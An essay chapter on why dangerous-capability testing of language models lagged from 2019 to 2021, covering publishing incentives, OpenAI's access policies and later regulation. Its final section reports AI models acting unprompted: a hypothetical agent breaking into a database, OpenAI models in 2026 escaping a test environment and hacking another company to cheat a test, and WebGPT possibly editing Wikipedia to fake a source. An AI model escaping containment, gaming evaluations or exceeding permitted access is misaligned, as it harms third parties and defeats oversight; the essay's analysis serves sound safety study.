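Even without a promise to repeat the Codex tests, somebody might have repeated them if there had been a reward for it. According to the third explanation for the delay, there was none. Many of the people who studied misuse worked at universities, where careers depend on publishing, and content harms made better papers than catastrophes did. The argument runs as follows:

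1. Researchers choose projects that they can finish and publish.
2. A study of content harm needs a cheap measurement, easily available subjects and an interested audience, and researchers had all of these.
3. A catastrophic capability test needs weapons or security experts, secrecy and repeated access to unreleased models, and its results may be too dangerous to publish.
4. Researchers would therefore have studied content harms even if they thought catastrophes mattered more.

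Some studies can take far more of their participants' time than others. The second Cornell survey had 600 readers. If each reader took five minutes, which is only a guess, the survey took 50 hours of their time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people and 39 four-hour sessions, or up to 23,868 hours, almost 480 times as much. Testing for bias needs no human subjects. Solaiman and colleagues gave GPT-2 an opening about a criminal, collected at least 100 continuations and counted how many described a man.

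The incentive to publish explains the lack of laboratory trials much better than it explains the lack of technical question sets. A question set would have cost much less than a laboratory trial, and academics like to publish them because other researchers use and cite them. Researchers could have written a paper like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues using questions about the steps in an attack, even if they had to keep the most dangerous questions private.

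It also helps explain why nobody repeated the tests that did exist, because repeating a test makes a weaker paper than introducing one. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, that specific technical innovations largely drove academic publishing in the field. Many language researchers had dismissed GPT-2 as nothing special because it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, and an old test on a new model would have impressed them even less.

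### The terms of the GPT-2 partnerships

OpenAI limited what the four institutions that worked with it on GPT-2 could study. In May 2019, it invited outsiders to study bias, the potential for misuse and the detection of machine-written text, and its staff had to approve each project. Besides Cornell and Middlebury, OpenAI chose the University of Oregon, which was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin, which was studying whether statistical methods could still detect text from GPT-2 after the model had been fine-tuned.

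Reaching an agreement took what Solaiman and colleagues called "extensive negotiation". The standard version had these terms:

- The partner could use the model only for purposes approved in advance and could not pass it on.
- The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end.
- The partner had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
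- The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited.

These terms were understandable given OpenAI's nervousness about the model, but the condition on publishing would have affected some subjects much more than others. A political scientist who found that readers believed GPT-2's news stories could expect to publish, but a biologist who found that the model gave real help with a pathogen would have given OpenAI a good reason to refuse, and might well have agreed with the refusal. Research on catastrophic capabilities was therefore less likely to be published the more danger researchers found. In principle, this would deter them from doing such research, although there is no sign that OpenAI ever refused permission or that a biologist ever asked for the model.

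The history of the fake news model GROVER is better evidence that academic rewards shaped the research. Toby Shevlane, who later led the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks, interviewed the project's lead author for an Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. According to the thesis, the team first asked for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered only a demo of one of the smaller models, without the parameters or any control over how the program chose each word. The team decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model.

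Another researcher told Shevlane that GROVER was a smart move because it made for a good paper. Shevlane himself thinks AI researchers had turned OpenAI's warning into a question they could answer by their usual method of building a model and evaluating it. They could not have answered a question about weapons that way.

### Access to GPT-3

Access became easier with GPT-3, because OpenAI could let researchers use the model without giving them a copy. But in September 2020, OpenAI reported that it was starting its free academic programme with "a very limited number of researchers", had tens of thousands of applicants, and was giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

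The application form also listed other subjects, including misuse and "model exploration", which meant looking for abilities that OpenAI had not yet found. Someone who wanted to test GPT-3's knowledge of chemical weapons could have applied under either heading. They would have had a worse chance than someone who wanted to study stereotypes, because OpenAI, rather than a university, chose which subjects to favor.

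Four months after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 service, more than 15 universities were using it. Shevlane found that researchers learned a lot despite usage limits and having no access to the model's parameters. A senior member of OpenAI admitted that users, by writing better prompts, had got much better code out of GPT-3 than the company's staff had. But nobody had organised these users to look for anything dangerous.

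*OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (Axios, 2021) reported that OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, letting developers in supported countries start at once. After that, lack of access can explain why academics ran no tests for catastrophic capabilities on models OpenAI had not yet released, where a warning would have been most useful, but not why they ran none on GPT-3.

### The 2016 election and the choice of experts

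OpenAI developed GPT-2 in 2018, when Americans were still arguing about Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election and were about to vote in the midterms. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people had given warnings such as "don't release this before the midterms". Another mentioned the misinformation that had spread on Facebook during both elections. The senior member had used the model to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the quality of the samples alarmed colleagues.

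People outside OpenAI had the same worry. Howard thought the most likely misuse was a foreign power spending about $100,000 to expand the kind of disinformation campaign that American intelligence agencies had already documented.

In June 2019, the House Intelligence Committee held what CNN (2019) described as Congress's first hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images made with AI. The chairman, Adam Schiff (2019), opened by recalling the fear during the 2016 election that Russia would mix forged documents with stolen ones. According to Kannan (2019), the witnesses included Danielle Citron, a law professor, and Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also testified, and his written testimony (2019) dealt with AI and fake content.

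OpenAI chose whom to ask for help based on this concern. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers were useful on technical questions such as detection, but had no idea how somebody might use a language model to topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI therefore consulted disinformation experts, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, activists working on online abuse, and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

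OpenAI was right that it lacked expertise and should look for it elsewhere. Because it was worried about elections, it found people who knew about elections, and it learned more about disinformation from their results. The same reasoning would have led it to biologists if it had been worried about biology.

Weapons experts may also have been harder to approach. In an interview on the day of the GPT-2 announcement, published as 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark said that AI researchers probably talked too little to militaries and that a stigma was forming around the subject. Clark was concerned about the safety of the militaries' own AI systems, not about testing what a model knew about weapons, but the stigma would have made either conversation more awkward.

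The election explains less about studies of later models. By 2021, OpenAI was testing whether Codex could write malware, so it could look beyond disinformation when a model's abilities suggested another risk. GPT-3's abilities did not obviously suggest a biological one.

### Separate research communities

The people who thought about harm from AI belonged to at least three groups, with different training and different places to publish.

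- Disinformation researchers came largely from political science, terrorism studies and security policy. They published survey experiments and policy reports about propaganda and the people who read it. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, for example, came out with Cambridge University Press in November 2020.
- Fairness researchers studied bias in data and models, who should answer for the harm that automated decisions do, and whether the people affected could understand those decisions. They had their own conferences, such as one on fairness, accountability and transparency.
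- Long-term AI safety researchers worried about systems much more capable than GPT-2. Some wrote philosophy in the tradition of Bostrom's "Superintelligence". Others published technical work on problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the second and third of these groups are. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by the terms they contained. Only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both fields, and 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. A small number of people and papers linked the two fields, with 5% of the papers accounting for more than 85% of the connections.

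These figures exaggerate the separation in one way, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Most of the period also falls after the early misuse studies, and the conferences leave out political science, so the figures provide little evidence about disinformation researchers.

Miles Brundage, for example, crossed these boundaries by working on both the 2018 report on malicious use and the Cornell paper. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he called the distinction between short-term and long-term concerns "super overblown" and admitted he had helped spread it.

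More contact between fairness and safety researchers would have been good for both, but it would not have produced a catastrophic capability test by itself, because neither group had much expertise in weapons. They would have needed to work with people like those at Spiez Laboratory, who were in none of the three groups.

Some OpenAI staff worried that far more advanced AI could threaten human survival. Shevlane found that this worry was part of the motive for withholding GPT-2, since these staff wanted AI researchers to get used to caution before it became essential. But the release process itself dealt only with the direct risks of GPT-2's text.

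Shevlane argues that institutions start from what they can control and then look for risks that fit. OpenAI controlled when it released each version of GPT-2, so it studied risks that depended on the timing. An organiser of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, similarly told Shevlane that speculating about human extinction in papers' impact statements would not help, because nobody could act on it. Shevlane's explanation fits OpenAI's behaviour better than academic incentives do, because OpenAI did not need a journal to accept its work.

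### The case for studying present harms

Many fairness researchers would say they chose to study present harms because people were suffering from them, not because of incentives. Roytburg and Miller call the strongest version of this view the "distraction argument". Its proponents argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that devoting them to unlikely future catastrophes takes them away from harm that is already happening, much of it to marginalised people. Those people then have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

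This was a good argument in 2020. Companies were about to build products on GPT-3, and researchers soon found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims, while nobody had shown that it could help with a catastrophic attack. The two kinds of research also competed for resources, because OpenAI's academic programme had so few places that accepting a weapons test might have meant accepting one fewer study of bias.

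Shevlane points out that when DeepMind's 2021 survey marked a risk as "observed", it usually meant that researchers had seen a model produce the troubling output, not that they had seen the output harm society. Studies of present harms therefore often relied on a prediction too, though one much more likely to be right than any prediction about biological weapons.

The argument justifies giving present harms most of the attention, but not all of it, particularly since weapons specialists could have written the first tests for catastrophic capabilities, and few of them would otherwise have been studying bias.

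### OpenAI was not a university

The main weakness in the argument from academic incentives is that academics did only part of the work. OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 had 15 authors, nine of whom worked at OpenAI, including the four who contributed most. OpenAI's staff, who did not need to publish in a political science journal, built the detector, ran the tests for bias, watched the forums and decided what to release. They also ran the security tests on Codex.

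OpenAI was short of time. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that in April 2019 a colleague had warned that it was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about release. OpenAI also lacked expertise. Solaiman and colleagues explained that it "cannot devote significant resources" to fighting state-backed attackers because the work was too specialised. Governments and some companies specialised in this work, but OpenAI's partners specialised in propaganda.

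OpenAI also had commercial incentives, especially from 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company, and VentureBeat put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $12 million. Some safety work made the product better. OpenAI reported in 2022 that customers much preferred models that followed instructions and were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. Customers can see that a chatbot has become less offensive, but they would probably never notice a test of its knowledge of virology.

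OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit would sometimes conflict, since powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, and it promised to invest in safety research even when doing so cost money. The Codex tests are some evidence that it meant this. But according to Shevlane, the researchers behind GPT-3 also wanted to avoid speeding up AI development elsewhere, so they delayed their paper and filled it with accounts of the model's weaknesses. Publishing a test that revealed a frightening new ability would have sped up that development.

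Neither OpenAI nor the universities had an organisation whose job was testing. Such an organisation has a reason to run the same test on every new model, to keep specialists whose knowledge it rarely needs, and to accept that some results will stay secret. Even an unremarkable result is useful to it. ARC Evals began doing this kind of work in 2022.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had already seen part of the problem in February 2019, when it doubted that any single research organisation could objectively evaluate the effects of its own work. EFF complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before academics and had published only a list of general risks. It proposed giving academics the model and consulting more experts before such decisions. That would have produced more, and probably better, research, but academics would still have chosen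 subjects they could publish on.

The lack of a testing organisation explains well why nobody followed up the Codex tests. It explains less well why nobody tried a first test of language models for biological or chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals managed such a test with MegaSyn, even though testing was not its job.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

Outside organisations now test many leading models before release, but developers still decide how much these testers can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get too little access, time and information to be confident in their results.

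Evaluators usually have black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. Some have less access than a GPT-2 partner that received the model itself. Evaluators may also be unable to fine-tune the model, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about one week. In 2019, OpenAI's partners had four weeks between progress updates. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

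Developers have reasons for these limits. Deeper access could expose trade secrets or help somebody steal the model, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and a staff member assigned to work with the evaluators.

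Evaluators also need to know what the developer has already found, so that they can look for gaps in its tests. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but it doesn't let the evaluator check how the developer got its results or what it failed to test.

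## What governments asked for

The fourth explanation for the delay is that developers built no tests for catastrophic capabilities because no government required them to. From 2019 to 2021, neither American nor European law required anyone to test a language model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Outside evaluators have to accept whatever access a developer offers unless a law entitles them to more.

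A company cannot sell certain medical devices or machines in the European Union until an outside body has assessed them. As a result, some firms make a living from assessments, and regulators have had to decide what counts as a pass. Under a similar law for language models, OpenAI would have had to pay an outside firm to repeat the Codex tests on each new model, and that firm might have found it worthwhile to hire a weapons specialist.

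### Rules based on intended purpose

On 21 April 2021, three months before OpenAI published the Codex paper, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* set out the first version of the EU's AI Act. The Commission sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them for:

- It proposed to ban some uses outright, such as subliminal manipulation likely to harm people.
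- It would allow high-risk uses only after an assessment. These were safety components of products such as medical devices, plus a list of other uses that mainly threatened people's fundamental rights, such as software for choosing whom to hire.
- It left most other uses alone, apart from some duties to tell people that they were dealing with a machine or looking at its work.

No company sells a model for making poison, so the risk that someone might use one that way could not put it in the high-risk group. The Commission also limited its list to uses whose risks had already appeared or were likely to appear soon.

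The proposal did little even about the harm that OpenAI had been studying. It required disclosure when realistic images, audio or video came from a machine, but not when text did. A website could have published GPT-3's news articles without disclosing that a machine had written them.

The Commission was willing to let developers check their own compliance for most of the uses on its list, partly because, it said, expertise in auditing AI was only just developing. This is a problem for the whole explanation, because a law can require an audit that nobody is able to carry out.

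In November 2021 the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a draft for the member states' governments to discuss, added an article on general-purpose AI. The article treated such systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would trigger none of the Act's requirements. This made some sense in a law modelled on product safety, since an inspector cannot check whether a product is fit for its purpose if it has none. But the article would have exempted GPT-3 at the stage when a single test could have covered everyone who later built on it.

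In a law of 1 January 2021, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. The law, which appears in the US Code as *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), also required NIST to support standards for testing AI for bias. It authorised $390.7 million over five years, although an authorisation only permits later spending and does not provide the money.

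The same law allowed NIST to work on the safety of AI systems, their resistance to attack, and any other area that its director considered critical to trustworthy AI. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) described it as voluntary guidance that encourages organisations to think about, discuss and monitor their AI systems. NIST could have begun developing tests for catastrophic capabilities in 2021 without any new law, but nobody had told it that a language model's knowledge of weapons was something to measure.

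### Requests from developers and academics

Calls for governments to measure AI came largely from people who built or studied it. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI urged governments to "measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems", but did not specify which capabilities it meant or who should measure them. It thought the results would help developers and governments decide what developers should publish. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misusing language models. Penalties could deter some people from misusing a model but would not show what the model could do.

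Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later moved to Anthropic and supplied the detail it had lacked. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI systems and track the results over time. It compared this to governments' use of inflation figures to manage the economy.

There was already a precedent for government testing of AI systems. In 2019 NIST published the results of testing more than a hundred facial recognition systems for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, with 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. The United States therefore had a public body that could run the same test on many companies' products, though these tests covered facial recognition rather than language models.

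"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, proposed early warning systems. One example was to follow public research on AI that could attack or defend software without human help. Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the two cared about catastrophic risks. But none of their suggested pilot projects would have tested whether a language model could help someone with weapons. The projects included finding out whom AI datasets leave out, counting research papers by country, and holding contests to find flaws in computer vision systems.

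The proposal also limited governments to examining what an ordinary customer could buy, without special access to companies' internal information. This would have made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but officials would have found a dangerous ability only after the public had it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, also from August 2021, came closer to the present system of testing before release. It recommended audits during a staged release, with a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors deciding who got early access. Either arrangement would have corrected a weakness of the GPT-2 partnerships, in which OpenAI picked the outsiders who examined its model. Auditors would also have had less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

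But the auditors would have looked for biases, limitations and security vulnerabilities. The Stanford report argued that the most powerful harms should not weigh heavily in decisions about release, because any group able to wage cyberwarfare or run a large disinformation campaign could probably build a similar model itself. It argued that these decisions should focus on harms from people who could use a model but not build one, such as spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests.

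That argument is reasonable for a well-funded government. It leaves out the untrained would-be attacker with a rented laboratory, who could not build a language model either but might want one for something far more harmful than writing fake reviews. So even the people asking for public oversight in 2021 were mostly not asking for tests of catastrophic capabilities, although OpenAI's 2019 wording was broad enough to include them.

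### The arrival of demand

Governments began asking for such tests in the middle of 2023. The main measures differ in how much they require.

| Date | Measure | Legal force | Does it ask for catastrophic capability tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments by leading AI companies | Voluntary | Yes, before release |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Binding until its repeal in January 2025 | It required reports of test results |
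| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | No power to compel developers | It runs the tests itself |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models, with a Code of Practice | Duties binding, code voluntary | Yes, for the most capable models |
| September 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding from January 2026 | Indirectly, through published risk assessments |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Yes, for cyberattacks |

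As early as July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to testing their models before release, with particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to whether a model could copy itself. They also agreed to look at bias and discrimination, so governments could ask for work on both present harms and catastrophes.

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made part of this a legal duty. Developers of the largest models had to give the government the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that made it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which is very close to the idea of uplift. But it set no test score at which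 a developer had to stop. According to NIST, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute instead of writing a law. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests models for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for autonomy. It depends on companies' cooperation for access to the models.

The EU eventually reversed the position of the 2021 draft. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties of their own, and developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock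 and colleagues found that the Code doesn't specify which kinds of access this means, since "appropriate" can refer to "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative.

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. Developers still choose the tests, but must publish a summary of the results.

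The latest American measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, although his administration had generally opposed regulating AI. The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that agencies must create classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

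Roll Call (2026) reported that the order assigns work on the benchmarks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The benchmarks do not cover biological and chemical risks, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests for these under voluntary agreements with developers. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences. According to King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight an overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

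Most of these measures would not have covered the models of 2019 to 2021. The Biden order's reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training, and then by 6. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives:

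6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

GPT-3's training compute was therefore about 1/317 of the American threshold and 1/32 of the European one. Even if the rules of 2023 or 2025 had been in force in 2020, they would not have applied to it.

### Whether demand started the testing

OpenAI tested Codex, and ARC Evals first tested GPT-4 and Claude, before the White House commitments, so the commitments cannot have prompted those tests.

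A wish to head off regulation is a poor explanation for the Codex tests, because OpenAI faced no rule requiring tests for catastrophic capabilities. The law then taking shape in Europe had no duties for general-purpose models, and its American counterpart was voluntary. That motive may explain some of what companies did from 2023 onwards.

Government demand can evidently start a test if it comes from people who know what to ask. The best example is the MegaSyn experiment, which a Swiss government laboratory prompted with a specific question about weapons. Congress, by contrast, gave NIST a broad mandate without such a question and got general guidance two years later.

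Government demand more plausibly explains why testing spread and lasted. The EU's duties apply to every developer above a certain level, including those that would never have volunteered. California allows developers to rewrite their frameworks but requires them to keep one in place.

The repeal of the Biden order offers a rough check on how much developers needed this pressure. From 20 January to 2 August 2025, neither American federal law nor the AI Act required them to test for catastrophic capabilities or report the results, but testing continued. For example, outside evaluators examined Claude Sonnet 4 before Anthropic released it in May. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires.

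This doesn't prove that the practice would have survived indefinitely. The EU had passed its law in 2024, so developers knew that binding duties were coming, and six months is a short time for a company to dismantle a testing team. Anthropic has since weakened some of its promises because it did not want to bear the burden alone, and a rule that binds every developer can solve that kind of problem. On balance, governments seem to have adopted an existing practice and made it harder to abandon.

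Developers also influenced some of what governments asked for. California's law largely requires the kind of safety policy that several developers had already adopted. Mondaq attributes the administration's change of course in 2026 to new models and their abilities. People learned about those abilities partly from tests that developers had run, so testing probably created some of the demand for more testing.

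### A rule written in 2020

If Congress or the EU had acted on the concerns of the time and required developers to test language models for misuse before release, lawmakers who wanted a numerical measure would probably have chosen one that already existed. The available measures covered whether readers believed a text, whether people could tell that a machine wrote it, and whether it was abusive or biased.

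A law might have allowed a model's release only if readers could recognise its news articles as machine-written at least 60% of the time. Readers recognised GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, so it would have failed. OpenAI could then have trained it to write in a more recognisable style until it passed, without changing how well it could answer chemistry questions. The company could also have truthfully advertised that the model had passed the government's misuse test.

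Correcting the law would have been slow. The EU took just over three years to turn the Commission's proposal into a final AI Act, more than twice as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to Codex. In the meantime, developers would have hired people to meet the existing requirement. In his 2024 essay on GPT-2, Clark warned that governments rarely give back powers. He was also wary of safety regimes that lack measured risks and well-developed threat models, and a content test written into law in 2020 would have lacked both.

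It is still hard to write a good rule of this kind. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, says that work on threat models is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. This makes it difficult to convert a test score into a level of risk, and even harder to decide where to set a red line. Legislators in 2020 would have had even less research to draw on.

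A law that funded measurement without specifying what to measure would have been a better choice. Congress could have given NIST funding, access to unreleased language models, and a duty to report each year which dangers it had tested for and which it did not know how to test for. NIST would probably have started with bias and fake news, but it would already have had staff and access when Codex came out, and it would have had to explain each year why its report did not cover weapons.

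Such an office would also have had to keep changing what it measured. In 2026 OpenAI again called on governments to develop common ways to measure AI, this time while discussing how much AI systems are speeding up AI research.

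## Misuse by people and action by the model itself

The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted systems by what people intended to do with them. According to the fifth explanation for the delay, researchers thought about misuse in much the same way, and assumed that any harm would begin with a person who wanted to cause it. Step by step:

1. Researchers defined misuse as something a person does with a model.
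2. If a person plans and directs an attack, the model contributes only its output, so it is enough to measure how good that output is.
3. Harm that a model causes without direction depends on other things, such as whether it can complete a long task and which methods it uses when nobody approves each step.
4. Researchers who started from this definition therefore had no reason to measure those things.

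This explanation covers less than the other four. At most, it explains the lack of tests for autonomy. It cannot explain why nobody tested GPT-3 for help with chemical or biological weapons, because a poisoner who asks a language model for advice fits the definition.

### Who intends the harm and who carries it out

Two questions help to sort the cases. Does any person intend the harm, and who takes the steps that cause it?

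- **Misuse:** a person intends the harm and uses the model to bring it about. A fraudster has a model write a letter that seems to come from a bank, then sends it to 10,000 people. The fraudster chose the bank, bought the addresses and will collect the passwords.
- **Accident:** nobody intends the harm, and it happens because something doesn't work. A nurse asks for a program that calculates doses of a medicine, and the model puts a decimal point in the wrong place.
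- **Autonomous action:** no person intends the harm, but the model takes the harmful steps, and takes them competently. A manager tells an agent, meaning a model that can use tools over many steps, to fetch last month's sales figures. Its password has expired, so it finds a weakness in the database, breaks in and copies the figures.

The manager permitted the task but not the method. Similarly, in July 2026 some of OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into another company's systems. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that no human directed the intrusion and that the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

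These definitions don't depend on whether the model intends harm, because there is no agreed way to find out. The agent that broke in to get the sales figures did so because it worked, and may have had nothing resembling ill will.

Some cases fall between misuse and autonomous action. A criminal might tell an agent to steal a hospital's records and leave it to work out how. That is misuse, but it requires nearly all the abilities that autonomous action does. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under a forum post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that much of the danger to humanity comes from negligence, which is neither intended nor quite accidental. Another, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. This dispute matters less to a tester than to a court,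 because a tester has to find out what the model can do and what it does, whoever is to blame.

### The boundaries of 2018 and 2019

Brundage and colleagues said their 2018 report covered only deliberate attacks. They thought earlier work had paid more attention to unintended harm, such as biased algorithms, and they left that subject to AI safety, which they called an adjacent area of research.

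The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered deliberate attacks by people and left harm caused by a model's own actions to other work. This division was sensible and almost certainly intentional. The report cited AI safety research that included "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, who was also an author of the 2018 report.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the typical example was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

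Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the split left out the pressures on the people involved, so they added a third category, structure. Their example was a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, so a better vision system would not have prevented the death. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

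On these definitions, the agent's break-in to the database is an accident, since the agent behaves in an unintended way. But it fits that category badly, because one of the main remedies for accidents was robustness, a system's ability to keep working when circumstances change. A more robust agent would be better at getting into the database.

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people concerned with misuse wanted to learn from fields such as biotechnology, while those concerned with accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers. Testing whether an agent will break into a computer requires both someone who understands break-ins and someone who understands how training shapes a model, and this division made them less likely to work together.

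This probably did not hold back the study of GPT-2, though, because the model could only continue a piece of text. It could not send a letter, run a program or open a web page, so a definition of misuse that excluded a model's own actions left out nothing GPT-2 could do.

### What a tester measures when the model does the planning

When a fraudster runs the operation, the model only has to write the letter, so surveying whether readers believe it is a reasonable test. The Cornell researchers' surveys of GPT-2's news stories were tests of this type. Shevlane and colleagues later made the general point that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply abilities the model lacks.

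If an agent runs the whole operation, the quality of the letter is only one of many details. The tester needs to know whether the model can choose the next step, notice that a step has failed and try something else.

| | A person directs the attack | The model acts without direction |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | One piece of the work | Every step |
| What to measure about its ability | The quality of that piece | Whether it can finish a long task and recover from mistakes |
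| Where the push towards harm comes from | The person's motives | The model's propensity |
| How to study that push | Watch what people discuss and build | Leave a forbidden route open and see whether the model takes it |

In 2019, OpenAI monitored forums for signs that people wanted to misuse GPT-2, but this would not have revealed what a model might do by itself.

### WebGPT and the Wikipedia edit

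In December 2021, OpenAI published a paper on a model that did take actions. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, answered questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a summary of the question and the current page, and replied with one command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. After up to 100 of these actions, it wrote an answer with references.

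The model had live access to the web while OpenAI was training it as well as afterwards. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, devoted a short section to the risks. If the browser could fill in forms, they wrote, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The people who demonstrated the browser would not have to show it how. The edit could emerge from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score:

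1. Training rewards answers that human judges are likely to prefer, and the judges want trustworthy references.
2. While trying out different actions, the model happens to edit a page and then cites it.
3. The answer scores well, so training makes the model more likely to edit a page next time.

The harm in this example is small, but it is a threat model with no human wrongdoer anywhere in it.

Nakano and colleagues judged the actual risk from WebGPT "very low". The model could only search with Bing and follow existing links, so it could not edit anything. They cited a science fiction novel for the idea that a sufficiently capable system might find a way round such limits, but WebGPT seemed far too weak to do so.

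They were more worried about future models and, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, warned that much more capable ones could pose much more serious risks. They thought developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving such models access to the web, even during training, and suggested that "tripwire tests" could help catch exploitative behaviour early. They didn't describe a specific test, but such tests usually plant an opportunity to misbehave and raise an alarm if the model takes it.

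OpenAI's judgement about WebGPT was probably right, and the short list of commands was a good reason for it. But the claim that the model was too weak rested on a general impression. The paper's evaluations all scored the model's answers, not its actions on the live web. People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On a set of questions designed to catch out people with common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true.

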